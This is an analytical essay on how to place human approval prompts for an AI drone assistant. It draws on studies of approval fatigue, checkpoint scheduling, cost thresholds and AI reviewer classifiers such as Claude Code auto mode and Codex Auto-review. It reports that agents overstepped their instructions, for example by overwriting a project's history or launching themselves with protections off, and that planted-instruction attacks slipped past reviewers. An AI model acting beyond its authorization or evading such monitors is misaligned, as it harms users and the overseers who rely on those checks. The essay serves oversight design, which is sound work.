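Fewer prompts did not lead people to refuse more unrequested actions in Yan's experiment, one of the few to test whether frequent prompts cause careless approval. Participants who were asked about every action answered 18 prompts and approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions. In a second group, an AI reviewer handled routine actions and left participants ten prompts, including all seven for unrequested actions. That group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions.

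The group with standing rules approved an even larger share (66.8%) of the unrequested actions it saw, but that figure excludes people who had chosen "never". Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes may be too few to cause fatigue, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit over a working day. Some approvals also reflected what people wanted. In the group that approved everything by hand, 30 of 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

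Cutting the number of prompts therefore looks necessary but not sufficient. The remaining prompts must come when the person can see a mistake and still act on it. When Wu and colleagues asked developers when they wanted an agent to check in, 65% chose before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose when instructions were ambiguous. The solar-farm equivalents would be a prompt before takeoff and a question about which north gate is meant when the site has two.

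### A model for placing the checks

Choosing when to ask for confirmation during a long task can be treated as a calculation. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) started by watching eight people supervise AI agents. Most looked at the result (confirmation), then searched the agent's steps from the beginning for the error (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while it repeated the work from the faulty step on (redo).

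Checking rarely saves confirmation time but makes each error more expensive, because the user has more steps to search and the agent has more to repeat. The model looks for the schedule with the lowest expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

```
T[i, j] =  t_confirm(j)
         + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × min_k T[j, k]
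         + Σ P(first error is at step m)
             × ( t_diagnose(i+1 to m) + t_correct(m)
                 + t_redo(m to j) + min_k T[m−1, k] )
```

The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. The term "min_k T[j, k]" is the expected time from step j onward if the user chooses the best next check, k. The second line covers the case where the check finds nothing wrong. The rest covers an error at step m, after which the user has verified only the steps before m and continues from there. The formula leaves out the time for running each step once, since every schedule includes it.

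To find the best schedule, the software starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards.

### A ten-row inspection

Suppose drone 2 has to photograph ten rows of solar panels, and in each step it flies to one row and photographs it. If the assistant miscounts after row 3, every later picture shows the wrong row. This fits the model's assumption that one error spoils the steps after it.

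This example uses invented values. Each step has a 95% chance of being right. The operator needs 10 s to confirm a batch of pictures and 5 s to inspect each step when looking for an error. Repeating a step takes 20 s. The example leaves out the time for correcting the assistant because, as Zhou and colleagues note, it does not change the best schedule.

With these values, the best first check comes after row 4. The table works through the formula for that check.

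| First wrong row | Probability | Diagnosis | Redo | Expected time after that | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5 s | 80 s | 63.1 s | 7.4 s |
| 2 | 4.8% | 10 s | 60 s | 56.8 s | 6.0 s |
| 3 | 4.5% | 15 s | 40 s | 49.9 s | 4.7 s |
| 4 | 4.3% | 20 s | 20 s | 44.2 s | 3.6 s |
| None | 81.5% | 0 s | 0 s | 38.4 s | 31.3 s |

Each row's contribution is its probability multiplied by the sum of its three times. Adding the contributions and the 10 s for the check itself gives about 63 s. After an error in row 1, the operator has to start again, so that row includes the total itself, which has to be solved for algebraically.

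If the operator finds no errors, the remaining checks come after rows 7 and 10. The alternatives are slower:

| Schedule | Expected time for checks and repairs |
|---|---|
| After every row | 118 s |
| After row 10 only | 86 s |
| After rows 4, 7 and 10 | 63 s |

The first pass over the ten rows adds 200 s to each schedule, so the best schedule takes about 8% less time in total than a single check at the end. The exact positions of the checks hardly matter; for example, moving the first check from row 4 to row 3 adds about a tenth of a second.

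Reliability matters much more. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the best schedule has only one check, after row 10. The model can also use a different reliability for each step. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the resulting schedule had checks closer together around a group of four error-prone steps. On the solar farm, that might mean an extra check where two rows are hard to tell apart.

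### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. All 48 participants supervised a simulated agent through shopping, image editing and a cooking game, and used both schedules for each activity. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the researchers based the errors on failures they had seen in real agents.

Tasks took an average of 229 s with the model's schedule instead of 265 s, a 13.54% reduction. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred this schedule, and 77% disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work. Each check was also 38% shorter because people had to consider only the latest steps.

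The time saved depended on when the agent went wrong. It was about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle of the task, but for late errors the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. An early check will therefore help most with an assistant that tends to misunderstand requests at the start, and less with one that fails at random.

The experiment did not test a check after every step, so it shows only that some intermediate checks are better than none. Participants also had good reason to pay attention, since six of the seven tasks each person supervised contained an error. The model even assumes that a check always finds any error present, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most errors. If an operator glances at four pictures and approves a wrong one, those rows count as verified in the model and are never checked again.

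The formula leaves out the battery power a drone uses while it waits for an answer. A coding agent can wait for hours, but drone 2 has to hover over row 4 while the operator looks. Checks during a flight therefore need a limit on how long the drone waits before returning to its dock. Alternatively, the drone can keep photographing while the operator reviews the earlier rows, though it may then have more rows to redo.

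### Commands that cannot be redone

The model measures every mistake by the seconds needed to redo the command. This works for a picture of the wrong row, because the drone can go back and take another. It fails for irreversible commands, such as cutting the motors at 40 m, because they have no meaningful redo time.

Even a very large redo time would not fully solve the problem, because the model's checks come after the steps they cover. Suppose the tenth step of a mission erases the logs, and every step is 99% reliable. With the values used above, the model would schedule one operator check, after the logs had been erased. The reliability of each step doesn't make this acceptable, because ten such steps have almost a 10% chance of including at least one error. Someone has to decide whether an irreversible command should run before it does.

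Zhou and colleagues recognize this limit and suggest adding factors such as money and risk to the formula. They also suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. The solar farm's risk tiers already require such a check for high and critical commands, so the time-saving schedule can cover the work between those checks.

Designers can also reduce the number of irreversible commands. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user reviews them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and asked the user fewer questions. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS still asks the user before an agent opens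 sensitive files.

A drone system could treat its data the same way, moving logs to a holding area instead of erasing them, and keeping photos on the site's server until the operator releases them. The flight itself can't be handled this way. For the ten-row inspection, the operator would approve the launch, look at the pictures after rows 4, 7 and 10, and approve any transfer of photos at the end. That makes five decisions instead of one for every command.

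## Letting low-risk commands through by rule, threshold or AI reviewer

In the ten-row inspection, the operator makes five decisions and every other command runs automatically. To justify this, a designer can compare the burden of a prompt with the harm it is likely to prevent. The designer can then use fixed rules, standing rules set by the user, or an AI reviewer to apply that comparison to each command.

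### When a prompt is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a proposed command is wrong, L the loss if a wrong command runs, d the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, and c the cost of asking, which is mostly the operator's time. The expected cost of each choice is:

```
Run without asking:   p × L
Ask first:            c + p × (1 − d) × L
```

Asking is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c, which means when p is above the threshold p* = c / (d × L).

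Suppose that asking costs $0.20 (c), or 18 seconds of an operator's time at $40 an hour, and that d is 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. The threshold p* is then about 2.9% for a command that could lose $50 and about 0.003% for one that could lose $50,000. The dollar figures are invented, but for any c and d, a loss 1,000 times larger divides the threshold by 1,000.

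If operators become more careless and d falls to 0.05, the formula's threshold for the $50 command rises to 8%. The software should then ask for confirmation less often, because a prompt that hardly anyone reads prevents little harm. The commands are no safer than before, however, and need a better check than the prompt.

A designer should also count, as drawbacks of asking, good commands that the operator refuses by mistake, the battery a hovering drone uses while it waits, and any loss of attention to later prompts. These are harder to measure than time, so the designer should treat p* as a rough guide.

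### Running, asking or dropping the command

This kind of calculation is older than language models. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email and estimated the probability that its user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz chose between these options by expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability:

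```
eu(act) = P(wanted) × u(act, wanted) + P(not wanted) × u(act, not wanted)
```

Asking and doing nothing have equations of the same form, and the program picks the option with the highest result. As the probability that the user wants the service rises, the best choice changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting.

The system acts when p, the probability that the command is unwanted, is below the threshold p*, and asks when p is above it. Horvitz gave a single utility to asking about an unwanted service. Splitting that utility into the burden of the prompt and the loss from a missed mistake shows how much the value of asking depends on whether the person reads the prompt.

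The boundary between asking and dropping the command matters for drones too, because some commands are too doubtful to run even with a prompt. If a correct command is worth V, asking is better than dropping it only when (1 − p) × V exceeds c + p × (1 − d) × L. The table uses an invented V of $5 and two values of d. The higher d is the share of forbidden proposals that reviewers refused when using Hossain and colleagues' ledger screen.

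| Loss if wrong | Reviewer catches | Run without asking if p is below | Drop the command if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 13.6% | 2.9% | 10% |
| $50 | 75.8% | 0.5% | 28% |
| $50,000 | 13.6% | 0.003% | 0.011% |
| $50,000 | 75.8% | 0.0005% | 0.04% |

If the reviewer is careless and the loss would be $50,000, asking for approval is the best choice only when p is between 0.003% and 0.011%. Above that range, asking is still better than running the command without review, but blocking it is better than both. So a rule that always requires approval for severe commands can still allow too much risk.

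LookOut's mistakes were tolerable because the user could edit or close an unwanted appointment. Horvitz also let the utilities change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, just as a prompt is more disruptive when a drone operator is landing another drone.

### How many clean trials are enough

To use any of these thresholds, a designer has to estimate p. The obvious source is the system's record, but a clean record proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n trials in a row without an error is (1 − e)^n. The highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

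```
(1 − e)^n = 0.05,  so  n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3 / e
```

This approximation, called the rule of three, puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n when n trials produce no errors. Drug researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

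It takes 101 error-free trials, or about two weeks at eight flights a day, to show that the $50 command is below its threshold. The $50,000 command requires about 100,000 trials, or roughly 35 years. A simulator could run that many trials much faster, but it would leave out anything its makers hadn't thought of, such as the crane that went up last week.

Robotics researchers ran into this problem with much smaller numbers. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robot skill had to succeed in at least 95 of 100 trials with no safety aborts. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% would have a 37% chance of passing the abort rule. Even after zero aborts in 100 trials, the upper confidence limit on the abort rate was 3.6%, slightly higher than the rule of three gives because the researchers used a two-sided interval. When they tested four borderline skills on 300 new layouts, one that had failed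 because of a single abort had an abort rate near zero.

Some agent systems stop asking for confirmation after a short run of approvals. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that ten clean approvals cannot rule out an error rate of about 26%. The run may also reflect the reviewer's behavior rather than the agent's reliability. If a person rejects the bad proposals and the count restarts after each rejection, a run of ten contains only proposals that the person accepted. The system then stops consulting the person who was filtering out the bad ones.

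Even at an error rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure. The trials must also resemble the commands that will run later, so a hundred calm-weather flights by one model provide little evidence about flights in wind after an update.

Finally, somebody has to check for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. At the solar farm, a flight that photographed the wrong row would be recorded as error-free if nobody looked at the pictures. The record should come from telemetry and checked photos, not from the assistant's reports of success.

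### Why stated confidence cannot replace p

A language model can write "97% confident" beside each command, but the other 3% is a good estimate of p only if the model is calibrated, which means that about 97 of every 100 commands it labels this way are right. If only 90 are right, p is 10%, well above the 2.9% threshold for a $50 loss.

LookOut's probabilities were better grounded because its classifier learned from about 1,000 emails labelled as relevant or irrelevant to scheduling, and kept learning from which messages led the user to open the calendar. A number that a language model writes in its answer has no such link to outcomes unless someone tests it. In Yan's test of a tool classifier, tools whose labels varied between runs tended to have lower confidence scores, but some still scored too high to be referred to a person.

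A confidence threshold also lets through the most dangerous mistakes, which are wrong commands to which the model assigns high confidence. Calibration can correct the confidence figures on average, but to confirm that a label of "99.997% confident" is accurate enough for the $50,000 command, the designer would again need about 100,000 commands with that label. The model's confidence is still useful for flagging doubtful commands for confirmation, but a high score is a poor reason to skip it.

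### Fixed allow, ask and deny rules

A fixed rule treats every command that matches its pattern the same way. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets the command run, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. Another mode blocks anything that would otherwise need a prompt, which suits automated jobs with nobody there to answer. A drone system could also block such commands at night.

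Patterns can miss commands they should catch. An ask rule for "git push", which uploads code, doesn't match the same command with an option between the two words. Anthropic also warns that a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive argument the rule's author didn't expect.

Users often write much broader rules. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that are nearly as permissive. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among OpenAI's internal users of Codex, its coding agent. One settings file let Codex launch another copy of itself with its protections switched off.

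Drone commands suit fixed rules better than shell commands do, because they have a few defined fields that a rule can check instead of matching text. For example, a rule can allow "turn camera" when the vehicle is drone 2, the drone is in the air, and the camera will point inside the site. Every argument needs a limit, and a command that matches no rule should go to the operator. Such rules are quick and easy to audit. However, they would allow a picture of the north gate even if the operator wanted the south gate, because both pictures are allowed.

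### Standing rules that users write

Users differ in what they want an assistant to do on its own, so a system can let each user set standing rules. In Yan's study of 113 people, 35 set such rules in advance for the four consequence categories. The others either decided on every action or answered only the prompts that an AI reviewer forwarded to them.

The group with standing rules blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that approved every action and 53.9% in the group with the AI reviewer. After adjustment, the standing-rules group trailed the group that approved every action by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and the AI-reviewer group by 14.5 points. The 14.5-point gap was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

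The rules people chose mostly explain this result. Most participants postponed their decisions by choosing "ask", which made up 114 of the 140 rules, while 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 unrequested actions back to the participants, who approved two-thirds of them, while the "never" rules blocked only 31.

Broad categories explain some of this reluctance. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked both the airport ride, which the task required, and the lounge pass, which it did not. But every private-data action in the simulation was unrequested, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything requested, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". Their choice is understandable, since they did not know what would come up during the day.

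It is less clear why this group approved more of the prompts it saw. The absence of people who chose "never" can't fully explain the result, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, but the gap was slightly larger among the original participants. The simulation was short and had no real consequences, so behaviour over months could differ.

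Standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they did not reliably save time when setup time was included. Participants who used the rules felt just as much in control as the other groups did, so a designer can't judge the rules by asking users how safe they feel.

For the solar farm, narrower questions would probably help. "May drone 2 take photos of the gates and store them on the site's server?" is easier to settle in advance than "May the assistant take photos?", which people may answer with "ask". The settings page could also show how many of last week's commands each answer would have sent to the operator.

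### Rules that software infers

Software can also write the rules itself. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users control an agent's permissions. Six accept rules in ordinary language. Five others predict the rules from context, such as the user's request, and one predicts them from a small set of the user's past decisions.

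Michael and Roesner looked for three properties in each system: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Every system has at least one of these, but none fully has all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two update their rules from the user's approvals without offering any way to prevent or reverse the change. In such a system, a few hurried taps by a drone operator could permanently remove a prompt.

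The survey also covers five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026. These agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that users could barely see or adjust. In the Claude chatbot, one setting read "Needs approval", yet Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. Codex let users switch its AI reviewer on and off, but only for all tools at once. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

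The researchers could not inspect the products' internal code, and these products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date. Even so, the lesson for a drone system is that the operator should be able to see every rule that can let a command through, know whether a person or the software wrote it, and delete it during a session.

### Inside Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with the AI reviewer from Anthropic's experiment. It became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. Before sending anything to this classifier, the software runs checks that take less compute, in a fixed order that Anthropic documents.

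The software first looks for a matching allow, ask or deny rule. It suspends allow rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one for all Python commands, and sends changes to certain protected files to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them. Next, it approves most actions that only read data and most edits inside the project folder, since the user can review those edits later. Finally, the classifier checks what is left, mainly shell commands and network operations.

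The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's actions apart from simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve something it otherwise wouldn't, and removes the results of the agent's actions because they may contain planted instructions. The drawback is that if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether that identifier came from a search or the agent made it up.

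In the design that Anthropic first described, the classifier works in two stages. The first makes a fast yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. However, on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, it raised the share of bad actions let through from 6.6% to 17%.

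In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. An AI reviewer of drone commands could make the same mistake by treating "get a closer look at the gate" as permission to descend to 3 m.

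Users can adjust the classifier with four levels of instruction, which Anthropic ranks. Hard denials apply whatever the user has asked for, and by default they cover sending private data outside. Ordinary denials come next, and a listed exception or a specific request from the user can override them, such as "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

The classifier is a model that reads instructions in prose, so even a hard denial works only if the model recognizes the case. A fixed deny rule applies before the classifier and doesn't involve the model. The classifier also applies limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it can lose them when the software shortens the conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

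When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. It resumes once the user approves the prompted action. These limits matter because each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to be wrong. If it had an independent 17% chance of missing each bad attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts probably resemble one another, so the true figure may be lower.

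### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use, looking at sessions its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

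This comparison is more relevant to practice than a test with planted commands, but it does not show that auto mode caused the difference. People chose their own mode, so careful users or safer projects may have been more common in one group. The sessions came only from accounts whose holders had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions.

The rates are also hard to compare because their denominator includes only flagged sessions. Suppose that each mode has 10,000 sessions and 24 cases of serious harm. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes are equally harmful. Anthropic did not say how often it flagged sessions in each mode, so a difference in flagging could explain the gap. A stronger study would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

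In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted attacks in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests that an AI reviewer of drone commands would also need reliable facts about the site. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

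### How Codex Auto-review differs

Codex works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that reviews an action only when Codex asks to go beyond those limits. The reviewer can approve the request, or refuse it and explain why.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the reviewer | Actions that rules and built-in approvals leave undecided | Requests that need approval to go beyond the current limits |
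| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, project instructions and the agent's actions | User's messages, the agent's visible messages, its actions and their results |
| After repeated blocks | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Misses when the agent goes too far | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

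The miss rates come from different tests, so they are not evidence that Codex's reviewer is better. Codex's reviewer sees results, while the other system's does not. Seeing results lets it check whether a file or job belongs to the user, but also exposes it to text planted in them. A drone reviewer could avoid much of this trade-off by receiving measured values, such as height and battery charge, but no free text from emails or map labels.

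Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect on prompts with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have produced 720 prompts instead of three. OpenAI advises users to improve the sandbox's limits before making the reviewer more permissive.

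The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, but this measures convenience more than safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI's testers also misled it into approving commands, and the company does not treat it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could act within the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

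Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode and Auto-review directly. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested them with 72 attacks that planted instructions in an agent's sources, running each attack ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, down from 19.03% without it. Most of the gap between the products probably comes from the agents rather than their reviewers, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so its current rate may differ.

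Zero successes in 720 attempts would put the upper bound on the attack success rate near 0.4% if every attempt were independent. But the attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios, and repeats of the same attack are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4%.

### An AI reviewer in the threshold formula

An AI reviewer lowers the threshold mainly because it is cheap. If each review costs $0.002, including the time lost to wrongful blocks, and catches 83% of mistakes, the threshold for a $50 loss falls from 2.9% to about 0.005%. Nearly every command that could cause real damage is then worth reviewing.

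Adding a person after the AI reviewer helps less than the person's own record suggests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI reviewer had allowed, or about 5%. With d at 5%, asking a person about a $50 command is worthwhile only if the chance of error after the AI review is above 7.7%. This supports using different checks for different mistakes, such as an AI reviewer to catch commands that don't match the request and an operator who can look at the dock.

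All these measurements come from software agents. A reviewer trained to spot a leaked password may be poor at judging a descent near a power line, and even one second of delay matters in flight. A drone also has a short list of commands, so there are fewer unfamiliar cases for a model to interpret. Fixed rules should therefore decide most approvals at the solar farm. An AI reviewer should be an additional check that can block a command but never override a fixed limit.

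### The low tiers at the solar farm

The table applies the threshold to the commands in the low and medium tiers. It uses invented losses and the earlier values of $0.20 per prompt and a 0.136 chance that the operator catches a mistake.

| Command | Loss if wrong | Threshold p* | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | $0 | None | None |
| Turn camera towards the gate | $1 | None | None |
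| Take three photos, stored on site | $5 | 29% | 9 |
| Disarm drone 2, landed in its dock | $20 | 7.4% | 40 |
| Descend by 10 m from 80 m | $50 | 2.9% | 101 |
| Fly to a waypoint inside the geofence | $2,000 | 0.07% | About 4,070 |

Reading telemetry and turning the camera have no threshold because a loss below $1.47 is too small to justify a prompt, even if the command is certain to be wrong. The software can let these commands run from the first day. Taking photos and disarming the drone need only a short record, provided the photos stay on the site and a sensor confirms that the drone has landed.

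The waypoint is harder because 4,070 clean trials would take almost 17 months at eight flights a day. But the $2,000 loss assumes a collision, and checks on height, route and clearance can make one much less likely. If the worst remaining outcome is a wasted flight that costs $15, the threshold rises to about 10% and 30 clean trials are enough. Reliable checks can therefore remove the need for thousands of trials, but a clearance check that uses old terrain data could still miss a new mast.

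Designers should not use the same calculation to decide whether commands that could injure someone need confirmation. A technician beside the dock has not agreed to the weight the designer gives an injury, and no realistic number of trials could show that the risk is below the threshold.

Once a command runs automatically, the operator no longer confirms it, so errors can go unnoticed. The operator at the solar farm could check a random sample of the logged photos each week and count the mistakes. After a change to the model, the camera or the map, the count should start again, and any command that needed an error-free record to run automatically should require confirmation again until it has a new one.

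## Running a command unless the operator stops it in time

Some commands are too doubtful to run without notice, but holding them until someone approves them does more harm than good. A designer can handle these commands with management by exception, in which the software shows the command, counts down a grace period, and then sends the command unless the operator has stopped it.

### What happens during the countdown

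The designer first has to decide when the countdown starts. Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, had participants supervise several simulated drones and, among other tasks, count green diamonds on images the drones sent back. Each image had a 20-second limit. The countdown started when the image joined a queue, not when the participant opened it, so anyone who spent the first 12 seconds on another task had eight left to count the diamonds.

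A drone assistant with the same countdown would give its busiest operators the least time to stop a command. Starting the countdown when the operator opens the proposal avoids this, but a proposal that nobody opens never runs. The software needs a separate rule for unopened proposals, and dropping them is usually safest.

During the countdown, the operator needs the preview panel, the time left, a Stop button, and a sentence such as "Drone 2 will fly to the east side of the gate at 14:09:30 unless you stop it." The sentence is necessary because identical countdowns can have opposite results when the operator does nothing. Miller's image task gave participants 20 seconds at each of three levels of automation. At the low level, the participant chose from eight possible counts, and at the medium level the software also highlighted the one it recommended. If the participant did nothing at either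 level, the image disappeared and counted as a miss. At the high level, the participant could only accept or reject the recommended count, and the software accepted it if the participant did nothing.

Miller's software also changed the level during the session, depending on how quickly the participant worked. It moved participants who fell behind towards the level at which not responding counted as agreement. This keeps images moving through the queue, but with dangerous commands it would remove the need for consent when the operator had the least time to object.

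Mixing levels of automation can cause mistakes even when those levels stay fixed. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews several experiments that used the same simulator. In two of them, participants assigned new targets to drones and then rerouted the drones. They performed better when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that people in the mixed condition lost track of what the automation was set to do. An operator at the solar farm could forget that route changes go ahead if the operator doesn't respond, while photo transfers do not. The two kinds of prompt should therefore look different.

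Other events can interrupt the countdown. The table gives one reasonable set of rules.

| Event | What the software does |
|---|---|
| The operator presses Hold | It stops the clock, and the command now needs explicit approval. |
| The assistant changes a value | It marks the change and restarts the clock. |
| Wind, battery or position leaves the set limits | It cancels the command and shows the reason. |
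| The panel loses its connection | It cancels the command, because the operator can no longer object. |
| The operator presses Stop | It refuses the command and any new countdown for the same command. |
| The clock reaches zero | It repeats its checks, sends the command and records "no objection". |

The record should not read "approved", because an expired countdown is no evidence that anybody looked.

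### What silence should mean

A countdown can also end in refusal. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records and limits what AI agents do on a person's own computer. The user lists the kinds of action that need a decision. When an agent submits one, PunkGo logs the request, reserves part of the agent's resource budget and holds the action, but the agent can continue with other work. If the user has set a time limit and it passes without an answer, PunkGo rejects the action. Fatmi's gate for software agents also denied or deferred actions when time ran out.

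Two further details of PunkGo would suit a drone system. PunkGo repeats all its checks on an action after the user approves it, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. The agent also loses 20% of the reserved amount when a request is rejected or expires, which stops it from flooding the user with requests. But this also penalizes a well-behaved agent whose user is away, and Zhang leaves the best rate as an open question.

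PunkGo's default may not prevent an action, because agents change files and run programs themselves, then submit the results for PunkGo to record. Unless something else makes the agent wait, PunkGo may refuse an action that has already happened. On a drone system, by contrast, the ground control station can itself hold the command.

A short calculation helps to choose between the two defaults. They differ only when nobody decides in time. Let p be the chance that the command is wrong, L the loss if a wrong command runs, and V the loss if a right command does not run now. Compared with refusing the command, letting it run gains this much on average:

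```
(1 − p) × V  −  p × L
```

The system should treat silence as consent only if this is positive, which requires p to be below V / (V + L). With invented values of $5 for V and $50 for L, the limit is about 9%. If L is $2,000, the limit falls to 0.25%. If the operator could approve the command later without losing anything, V is zero, and the system should treat silence as refusal however reliable the assistant is.

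This formula does not include the operator's attentiveness because it covers only the cases that nobody answered. Attentiveness does affect how many such cases there are, and so whether the countdown is worth showing. As with the earlier thresholds, a designer should not use the formula for commands that could injure someone.

### How many wrong commands a countdown stops

To stop a wrong command, the operator has to notice the countdown, reach a decision before it ends, and judge correctly. If these are independent, the share of wrong commands stopped is:

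```
a × F(T) × d
```

A countdown of T seconds stops a wrong command with probability a × F(T) × d, where a is the chance that the operator is looking, F(T) is the chance of deciding within T seconds, and d is the chance of judging correctly. Suppose that a is 0.7, which is a guess. The other two values can come from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues with four approval screens. Reviewers who used the ledger screen refused 76% of forbidden proposals and took a median of 33 seconds per decision, so d is 0.76 and F(33) is 0.5. A 33-second countdown would then stop 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.76, or about 27%, of wrong commands. Waiting for an attentive reviewer to decide would stop 76%.

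In other words, 73 of 100 wrong commands run instead of 24. A 10-second countdown would let even more of them run, because it would end before most reviewers had decided. Even with the plain prompt, the median decision took 16 seconds.

| Arrangement | a | F(T) | d | Wrong commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger, no countdown, attentive reviewer | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 76% |
| Ledger, 33 s, operator known to be looking | 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 38% |
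| Ledger, 33 s | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 27% |
| Plain prompt, 16 s | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 16% |
| 33 s, reviewer as careless as Anthropic's testers | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.136 | 5% |

A countdown can also cancel the benefit of a better panel. If 90% of reviewers with the plain prompt decided within 33 seconds, the plain prompt would stop 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.45, or 28%, of wrong commands, slightly more than the ledger in the same time. Reviewers with the ledger judge better, but half of them are still reading when the command runs. A designer who adds useful information to the panel should therefore lengthen the countdown.

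The model is rough. People who can see a clock will probably hurry, which raises F and lowers d by unknown amounts. Wrong commands may take longer to judge than right ones, in which case using the median for all proposals overestimates F. The 33 seconds come from office tasks such as checking invoices, and a simple visual judgement can be much faster. In the pilot studies that Miller used to set time limits, people took about 11.5 seconds on average to count the shapes on an image, including the time the image spent in the queue.

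The value of a is the most doubtful, because an operator can sit at the desk and still miss what is happening. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) measured how long simulated drones waited for attention from an operator supervising four of them. In quiet sessions, 63% of the waiting happened because the operator had not realized that a drone needed anything, compared with 72% in busy sessions. Operators who lost more time this way also scored much worse on the mission (correlation −0.89).

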